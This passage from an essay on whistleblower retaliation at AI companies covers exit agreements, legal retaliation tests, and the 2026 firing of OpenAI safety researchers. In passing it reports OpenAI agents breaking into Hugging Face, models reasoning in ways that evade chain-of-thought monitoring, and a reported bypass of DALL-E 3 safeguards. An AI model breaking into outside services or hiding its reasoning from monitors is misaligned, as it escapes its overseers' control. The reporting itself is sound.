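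On 23 May OpenAI reversed its policy. It told former employees in a memo, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees.

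It was difficult to check which former employees OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported a release. Others may have been released without reporting it. One former employee explained in the comments that OpenAI's email had released him from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he had to ask the company for permission to say he had been released.

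OpenAI used these terms for departing staff generally, so the threat to their equity was not retaliation for any particular safety report. It would have been retaliation if the company had cancelled someone's units or barred a sale because of what that person had reported. The published accounts describe threats, and OpenAI denies ever carrying one out.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, while four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person then working at either company who signed by name. According to AIWI, he still works there and leads a research team.

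The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by hindering a vested economic benefit.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
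- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might decide too early that the other processes have failed. The signatories tried to limit this risk by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, but they didn't specify who would judge its adequacy.

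OpenAI's reversal less than two weeks earlier had already met much of the letter's first request. A company spokesperson responded to the letter by saying that OpenAI agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous hotline that had opened that spring. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On 1 July, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about a complaint against OpenAI. The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

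The SEC doesn't have to prove that a contract silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form used in internal investigations. The form warned witnesses that they could face discipline for discussing an interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC said it knew of nobody the form had stopped from speaking. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards, even though they could still file complaints.

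Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the complainants' law firm, lists four alleged violations: OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reports to the SEC, and staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and waive payments that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

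The General Release expressly let former staff give information to federal agencies, which weakens the first two allegations as applied to that document, though the complaint also concerned other agreements. The waiver of payments is more of a problem for OpenAI, because a signatory gave up any money she might recover if an agency pursued a claim on her behalf. OpenAI could argue that this didn't include SEC awards, which come from a government fund, and another clause does limit the waiver to money "from OpenAI". But an employee with seven days to decide could easily have concluded that she would receive nothing for going to the SEC.

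The complainants asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company, make it tell past and current staff about their rights, and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI wanted to protect employees' rights and had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process, according to heise's *OpenAI*.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The number of requests would help show whether staff thought they needed the company's consent. AIWI reports no publicly disclosed SEC action on the complaint. The SEC investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it, so the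 lack of a disclosed action is weak evidence about whether the allegations were sound.

### Other legal limits

Rule 21F-17 covers only what people tell the SEC. In California, a separation agreement can't stop a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and she must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline could narrowly meet the lawyer-consultation requirement. Another California law forbids employers from demanding a release in exchange for wages already due, but whether vested units count as wages is debatable. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from using contracts to block the reports it protects.

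Federal labour law protects discussion of working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a hospital broke the law merely by offering laid-off workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The protection excludes supervisors, and it may not cover a warning that a model endangers the public, since that is not clearly about working conditions. Federal law also gives limited immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers. S. 1792, the pending federal bill, would prevent contracts from waiving its protections.

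These laws are unlikely to protect a former employee whose criticism of a dangerous but lawful practice appears in a newspaper. She might still win under ordinary contract law, for example by arguing that OpenAI gave her nothing new in return for her promise not to disparage it. Beth Barnes, who signed the General Release and was head of research at METR by 2024, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that legal advice had later convinced her the release was probably unenforceable. But few people would want to test that in a dispute, because the release required private arbitration, split its cost equally and generally made the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

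### Testing the employer's argument

An employer might defend all of these terms by arguing that trade secrets need protection and employees sign voluntarily, so the terms are fair.

Trade secrets need protection, as do details that would help an attacker. This justifies a confidentiality clause, but a narrower one than OpenAI's, which also covered the company's "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies". In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the open letter, separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation replicate a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. He puts safety systems that give no competitive advantage in the second group. The distinction is useful, but some details of those systems could still help an attacker.

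Protecting secrets doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause, because a confidentiality agreement already prohibits criticism that reveals them. A company may be unable to answer a hostile former employee without disclosing confidential facts of its own, but defamation law already covers false statements of fact, and OpenAI's non-disparagement clause covered true ones as well.

Whether a signature is voluntary depends on what the employee would lose by refusing. Severance pay is usually extra money, so someone who turns it down keeps everything she has earned, whereas someone who refused OpenAI's terms risked losing pay she had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, but most people would not risk 85% of their family's wealth as he did. Vox reported that OpenAI resisted when departing staff asked for more time to consult a lawyer. Not everyone felt coerced. Barnes wrote that she was fairly sure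 it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity, and that she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable criticism.

A voluntary agreement can be unfair to people who never signed it. An employee and a company may both be happy to exchange money for silence, while the public loses a warning it needed. Courts won't enforce a promise to conceal a crime for much the same reason. The argument that employees agreed voluntarily therefore works for a narrow confidentiality clause. For severance terms, it shows at most that the employee was treated fairly. It fails for a clause that took away equity people already owned if they criticized the company.

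### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's standard severance agreements also included non-disparagement terms. After public discussion of the terms in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June, according to AIWI. He said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. The removals began nine days after OpenAI's reversal, so the scandal at OpenAI probably prompted them.

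AIWI doesn't describe any threat to vested equity at Anthropic, which makes the terms less coercive than OpenAI's. But the people who accepted them still promised not to criticise a company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. A promise not to enforce a clause also protects them less than a release would. If a former employee criticised its military contracts, for example, Anthropic could say that this wasn't a safety concern.

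Much less is public about the other companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores developers on whether they have said publicly that their agreements can't prevent safety whistleblowing. In the edition that AIWI dates to January 2026, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. A zero means that the company has published no such protection, so its contracts could be harsh or quite ordinary. One person who had worked at both OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote in 2024 that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement and that his only restriction from Alphabet was a temporary non-solicitation clause, which typically forbids recruiting former colleagues. His account suggests that Alphabet did not impose non-disparagement agreements on all employees.

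### What ended the practice, and what remains

Publicity ended the practice at OpenAI. The company apologised the day after the Vox report and changed its terms within a week, more than five weeks before the letter to the SEC. Sayidali and colleagues also credit media coverage. Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff that his team had noticed the equity provision about a month before the story, so the company might eventually have changed it without the coverage. Legal pressure had achieved less, since the former employee who consulted a lawyer only got OpenAI to replace one threat with another.

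The press could report the terms partly because Kokotajlo had not signed them, so he could name the sum he was risking without breaking a promise of secrecy. A few other former staff had not signed either, but the terms did not become widely known until he spoke.

By 2026, former OpenAI employees were criticising the company openly. Twelve asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it in 2025, and Jacob Coxon criticised it in September 2026 while he still held its equity. But OpenAI changed its policy voluntarily and could reverse the change for new contracts, subject to the limits above. Its 2024 release of former employees from non-disparagement clauses also left out those whose clauses were mutual.

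Confidentiality agreements are still standard. Barnes thought in 2024 that they suppressed criticism more than non-disparagement clauses did, because they cover anything a person observed at work. She also pointed to informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate on research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

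## Reassignment, isolation and the loss of resources

An employer can also put pressure on a critic who stays at the company. It can take away her team, her projects or the computing power she needs for experiments without changing her title or salary. This is harder to challenge than a dismissal, because managers routinely move people and budgets for reasons unrelated to any report. She has a claim only if the change is serious enough to count as an adverse action, and American courts don't all apply the same standard.

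### How serious the change must be

The best-known test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006). Sheila White drove a forklift at a railway yard in Tennessee and was the only woman in her department. After she complained that her supervisor had insulted women, the railway suspended him for ten days. The manager who told her about the suspension also moved her from the forklift to ordinary track work. A few months later, the railway suspended her for 37 days without pay, then concluded that she had done nothing wrong and gave her back pay.

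The justices held that an action counts if it might well have "dissuaded a reasonable worker" from complaining. The railway argued that forklift driving and track work fell under the same job description, and that White had received back pay. The court rejected both arguments because track work was dirtier and harder, forklift driving carried more prestige, and many people would find a month without a paycheck a serious hardship even if the money came later.

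Whether a reassignment is unlawful under this test depends on the circumstances. A supervisor's failure to invite a worker to lunch is only a petty slight, but excluding her from a weekly training lunch that matters for her career might well deter other employees from complaining. White's complaint was about sex discrimination, but OSHA uses much the same test for whistleblowers.

In California, treatment must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of a job to count as retaliation. The state's Supreme Court adopted this test in *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), rejecting one based on whether the treatment would deter a reasonable worker. A regional sales manager had refused an executive's order to fire a saleswoman he considered not attractive enough. She said her superiors then asked her staff for complaints about her and criticised her work. The court interpreted the test broadly,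 to include harm to a worker's performance or chances of promotion, and allowed courts to consider a series of small acts together. California courts have since applied the same test to section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law.

If an AI company cuts a researcher's allocation from 1,000 chips to ten after she reports a danger, she could probably satisfy both the *Burlington Northern* and *Yanowitz* tests, since she can no longer do the work on which the company will judge her. The tests are more likely to give different results when the employer acts outside the workplace. If the company made a flimsy report about her to the police, it might well frighten her colleagues into silence, which is enough under *Burlington Northern*. Under *Yanowitz* she would also have to show an effect on her job.

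Transferred workers sometimes cite a newer Supreme Court case, *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). The city's police moved Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow from an intelligence unit to a uniformed job. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular weekday schedule and a take-home car. The court held that she had to show only "some harm" to the terms of her employment, not significant harm. But Muldrow alleged sex discrimination, and the court left the stricter standard of *Burlington Northern* in place for retaliation claims. A whistleblower therefore can't rely on *Muldrow* to argue that every unwelcome transfer is retaliation.

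### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

The best-documented example of a punitive transfer comes from the Hanford site in Washington State, where the US government once made plutonium for weapons and now stores 53 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. The Department of Energy hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. Bechtel subcontracted part of the work to URS, whose engineer Walter Tamosaitis managed the plant's research group.

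Most of what is known about Tamosaitis's removal comes from emails in *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (2014), a federal appeals court opinion from the Ninth Circuit. A review had identified 28 technical issues, and by 2010 the only one left was how to mix the waste in certain tanks. Tamosaitis feared that poor mixing could let explosive hydrogen build up or plutonium clump together and start a nuclear reaction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). He wanted until September to solve the problem, but Bechtel stood to lose a fee of five or six million dollars if it didn't close the issue by the end of June. Bechtel declared the issue closed on time.

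Tamosaitis took a list of 50 environmental and safety concerns to a meeting that Bechtel hosted. He also sent it to Bill Gay, a URS manager, and emailed consultants, hoping they would oppose the closure. On 1 July Frank Russo, Bechtel's project director, wrote to Gay: "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." Gay answered that Tamosaitis would "be gone tomorrow". The next day URS told him to hand over his badge and phones and leave the site.

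He had supervised a $500 million programme and between 15 and 50 people. URS moved him to a basement office away from Hanford, with nobody to supervise. The ABA Journal's *Whistle-Blowing Employee of Government Contractor Testifies About Banishment to Basement Office* reported that he told a Senate subcommittee he had sat there for nearly 16 months. His lawyer said that he had no meaningful work for 15 months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015). Type Investigations (2014) reported his claim that no manager had spoken to him in over a year, but also that URS had recently sent him around the country as a sort of in-house consultant. URS offered him other posts, but they required him to relocate, and the main one was abroad. He later lost an annual bonus worth between $30,000 and $100,000, and URS ended his employment in October 2013.

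Tamosaitis complained to the Labor Department within a month of his removal under the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers who report safety violations to their employer. The department had not decided the case after a year, so the act allowed him to go to federal court. The district judge ruled for URS without a trial, finding that Bechtel alone was responsible for removing him and that URS had not worsened the terms of his employment.

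The Ninth Circuit disagreed on both points. It held that an employer that moves a worker to satisfy a customer can be liable if it knows the customer wants to retaliate, even if the employer itself bears him no ill will. URS argued that its contract let Bechtel demand the removal of anyone it found objectionable. The judges doubted that the contract allowed removal for an unlawful reason, and noted that Gay had acknowledged he would have protested if Bechtel had wanted a woman removed because of her sex. They also held that a jury could find the new job worse because Tamosaitis had lost duties and a bonus. The reasoning could help contractors' employees who test models for an AI developer, if courts adopted it under a law that covers them.

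Four months earlier, he had lost a separate case over the same transfer. In *Tamosaitis v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2014), the Washington State Court of Appeals dismissed his claim that Bechtel had interfered with his employment. The claim was not based on a whistleblower law and required a financial loss, but the reassignment itself had not reduced his pay, and the lost bonus came too late to count. The court also described the events less favourably to him, as a series of professional disagreements and souring relationships. In its account, an outside advisory group had complained that one of his emails disparaged the group and misrepresented its position, and this complaint led to the request for his removal.

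No jury decided between these accounts. The Ninth Circuit was deciding only whether Tamosaitis should get a trial, so it had to interpret the evidence in the way most favourable to him. URS had not admitted retaliation; the court wrote in its amended opinion, *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2015), that the company had "assumed" it. Dale Knutson, the Energy Department's project director, denied under oath that he had any part in the decision.

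AECOM, which had acquired URS, settled in August 2015 for $4.1 million, with a jury trial due the following year. Its spokesman said it wanted to avoid the cost and distraction of litigation and that it "strongly disagrees that it retaliated against him in any manner". The size of the payment suggests AECOM saw a real risk of losing, but the settlement isn't a finding of fact, and the emails are better evidence of whether it retaliated.

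His employer disputed his technical warnings, but the Energy Department ordered a full-scale test of the mixing system and halted construction of two large facilities at the site, the Los Angeles Times reported. A worker can be a victim of retaliation even if his warnings are wrong, but the department's response makes it harder to argue that the company moved him for poor judgement. In the federal appeal, nobody claimed that he was careless or incompetent.

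### The computing power promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team

AI researchers can lose their ability to work if they lose access to computing power, or compute, because many experiments need large numbers of expensive chips. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

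Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Replying to Leike, Sam Altman agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. He did not dispute the complaint about compute.

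It is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. It covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023, which would be only 5% of the total if supply later quadrupled. OpenAI could also argue that it had until 2027 to provide that compute. El Touny (2026) writes in *Whistleblowing as a Shield* that OpenAI told senators in July 2024 that it was dedicating 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts such as risk evaluations. This commitment is easier to meet than a promise to fund one research problem, because a company has to do much of this testing before any launch.

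Refusing a research team the chips it needs could count as an adverse action under either *Burlington Northern* or *Yanowitz*, but there is no public evidence of a report that the refusals could have punished. Leike described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, but did not claim that they withheld compute because someone had reported a danger. Sutskever had voted, as a director, to remove Altman in November 2023, which might have given Altman a motive to weaken Sutskever's team, but nothing published connects that vote to the refusals. OpenAI appears to have underfunded safety research it had publicly promised to support, which is a serious criticism even if nobody was punished.

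### Later changes to safety teams

OpenAI has since dissolved other teams. Its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He said he wanted to do research more independently, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. In February 2026 the company disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. Neither man has publicly alleged retaliation.

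A reorganisation can weaken employees' legal position. If a company moves a safety researcher to a product team, she may lose SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers she notices afterwards, although her earlier reports stay protected. This could happen even if the company had a good reason for the move and wasn't responding to her reports.

### Timnit Gebru and Shane Jones

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she left in December 2020. She had co-written a paper about the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would agree on a date to leave if it refused. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising how Google treated staff from under-represented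 groups.

Google then wrote that it was accepting her resignation immediately, because parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline and that it ignored relevant research. Members of her team answered that nearly half of the papers in the company's review system were submitted with a day's notice or less. If that is right, Google enforced a rule against her that it often waived for others. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that her departure had made some employees doubt their place at Google, but did not say the company had retaliated.

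El Touny says Gebru was dismissed after writing the paper and doesn't give Google's account. The paper may not be her best legal argument, because research on a technology's risks isn't clearly a report of illegal conduct. American law does protect employees who oppose discrimination at work, and Google cited her email to the group as its reason for ending her employment immediately, so a court might have had to decide whether that email was a protected complaint. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, alleging that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

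Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, kept his job after raising concerns about AI image generators. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He deleted the letter after, by his account, Microsoft's legal department told him to. He said the department promised him an explanation but never gave one. He later wrote to US senators, the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about violent and sexualised images that the company's Copilot Designer could produce.

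Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for reporting them. OpenAI said the technique Jones had found did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft later blocked some of the prompts he had identified. The case collection of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), last updated in March 2026, lists product changes as the outcome and Microsoft as his current employer.

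An instruction to delete one post would probably not be an adverse action by itself, particularly if the post revealed a weakness that others could exploit. It would be more serious if the legal department had threatened Jones's job. He still works at Microsoft, which is reasonable evidence against a purge but doesn't rule out smaller penalties that outsiders would not see, such as a missed promotion. El Touny claims that every AI whistleblower she describes lost their job, but Jones's case suggests that this isn't true of all AI whistleblowers. She doesn't include him, and she counts people who resigned in protest together with people who were dismissed.

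### The anonymous cases

AIWI has also published summaries of 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, including six about OpenAI, five about xAI, and others about Anthropic and Meta. Several concern the loss of safety resources. According to the summaries, OpenAI disbanded two dedicated safety teams in under two years, safety evaluations of flagship models shrank from months to days, and xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025.

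These allegations concern how companies spend money. A shortage of safety staff is retaliation only if the company created it to punish someone for a report, and AIWI's overview of the anonymous cases doesn't describe a company cutting any worker's duties or resources for that reason. In another of the cases, xAI's safety staff reported internally that they were being exposed to child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on their concerns. Ignoring a report can be dangerous and may break other laws, but it isn't an adverse action against the person who made it. To establish retaliation, that person would need to show that the company treated them worse after the report.

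AIWI compiled the collection from public information and didn't ask the companies to corroborate it, so its summaries don't include their responses. The totals can't show whether OpenAI treats its staff worse than Anthropic or Google does, because AIWI chose the cases from more than 70 it had found and because large companies that reporters follow closely tend to produce more cases.

### Telling a reorganisation from a punishment

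A transfer soon after a report is suspicious unless the employer had planned it earlier. Tamosaitis lost his post within days of circulating his list. In the same chain of emails, someone at the Energy Department invited Russo to use their message to "accelerate staffing changes", so somebody may already have intended to move people. That would help URS explain why Tamosaitis eventually left the project, but not why he had to leave the next day. The order of events at OpenAI is less incriminating. By Leike's account, the shortage of compute came before his public criticism, and the company dissolved the team after its leaders had decided to leave. A retaliation claim would have to rest on earlier internal reports, which are not public.

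It also helps to know what happened to comparable staff. Several other engineers agreed with Tamosaitis that the mixing system needed more testing, and Russo tried to persuade some of them to retract their opinions. If those who retracted kept their posts and those who persisted lost them, Tamosaitis's case would be stronger, but the court opinions don't include this information. Donna Busche, who was head of nuclear safety at the plant and also worked for URS, alleged in her own lawsuit that the company had retaliated against her, according to the Los Angeles Times. Her claim suggests a pattern but doesn't prove one. The Superalignment team can be compared with OpenAI's other research groups. If the company was refusing chips to everyone, the team's compute shortage had an ordinary cause. If only the safety researchers went without, OpenAI's leaders either valued the work less or wanted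 to weaken the people doing it.

The change in duties is clearest at Hanford, where a man who had run a large programme suddenly had nobody to manage. In an ordinary reorganisation, the company usually gives a senior employee useful work, since it is still paying him. OpenAI said it was moving the Superalignment researchers into its other research groups, and some continued to work on alignment there. They lost a team and a promised budget, but there is no public evidence that the company left them idle.

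An employer can answer much of this with a business reason that it recorded before the employee raised concerns. URS offered the appeals court little beyond its contract with Bechtel, and emails from the time pointed to Tamosaitis's objections. OpenAI said it ended the team to integrate its work more closely with other research. That is plausible, since the team had just lost both its leaders, but it doesn't explain why the company had earlier refused the team compute. OpenAI probably has records of who asked for chips, who refused them and which projects got them instead, and a researcher who sued could ask a court to order the company to produce those records.

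## Leak investigations and searches of employees' devices

A leak investigation can hurt a critic before anyone decides that she did something wrong. She may have to hand over private messages, she may lose access to her work, and colleagues may start to avoid her. But any company with valuable secrets has to investigate leaks, and an investigation done in good faith involves much the same steps as one meant to punish a critic.

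### How an investigation runs

A leak investigation may start with a news story containing a detail that only staff should know, an alert from software that detects large downloads, or a tip from a colleague. The company's insider-risk team, which looks for leaks, theft and espionage by people with legitimate access, then tries to work out who had the information.

Investigators usually start with access logs, which record who opened a document, copied a file or entered a building. The logs give them a short list if only thirty people opened the document, but are of little use if the whole company could see it, and investigators then have to narrow the field another way. Logs can also be wrong. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office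 to make it look as if he was there.

Investigators then interview employees. An employee often doesn't know what evidence the investigators have, and any company lawyer in the room represents the company. An at-will employer can fire her for refusing to answer. Investigators may also inspect devices. They can normally copy a company laptop without asking, but they need the employee's help to get into her personal phone, which may also hold her messages to a doctor, a lawyer or a regulator.

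Ideally, someone the employee hasn't criticised then decides on discipline, after hearing her response to the findings. American law doesn't generally require a private employer to choose an uninvolved decision-maker or to hear the employee first.

An employer can use any of these steps to pressure employees. It can pursue embarrassing leaks while ignoring favorable ones, or question its critics before it questions the people who had access to the leaked material. It can also search an employee's phone for evidence of a leak, find none, and fire the employee for something else it found there.

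In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. They failed, and no whistleblower lost a job, but the search was still improper. British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million later that year.

### The OpenAI inquiry of September 2026

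On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after a leak investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account.

The background is a disagreement about chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that overseers check for signs of deception. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that developers should keep such monitoring possible. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

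In the summer of 2026, some AI company workers discussed efforts to build models that would reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

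Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt through an inquiry by METR. OpenAI allowed the limited inquiry after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak said he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He also said he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, had wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property.

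On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused" on X, though he too worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read Signal messages exchanged with him. They found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages, which deletes each message after a chosen time. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

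About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

### What OpenAI told them, and what it told the public

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He said the only reason given was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

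Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. He recalled being told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang said she had once needed the inbox for work and had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and shared it with nobody. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal the company didn't have a problem with the access itself. The two reasons are consistent if OpenAI objected to something Wang did with what she read, but it hasn't publicly said so.

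On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

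OpenAI said the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI's spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved app but its use was not the sole reason for the firings.

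None of these public statements identifies a document, a recipient or a date. OpenAI may have good reasons for leaving out these details, since describing a leaked secret can spread it further, and companies rarely discuss former employees in detail. Those reasons don't explain why it would withhold the details from the three themselves, who say they never received a written explanation. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly.

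### What has happened since

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers gave Altman until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. No reply from OpenAI or lawsuit by the researchers appears to be public.

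The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. The letter doesn't say that either employee was among the three OpenAI fired, so the exchange is evidence of how the company responded to safety concerns, not of why it fired those three.

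California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and obstructed his investigation. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The state's claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, so the court won't have to decide why OpenAI fired anyone. The case could still reveal internal records about how the company monitored its models, one of the things Korbak says he warned about.

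The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. So far it has not. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Margaret Mitchell

OpenAI fired two researchers after a leak investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* identified them in April 2024 as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the team. It wasn't clear then what OpenAI accused them of leaking.

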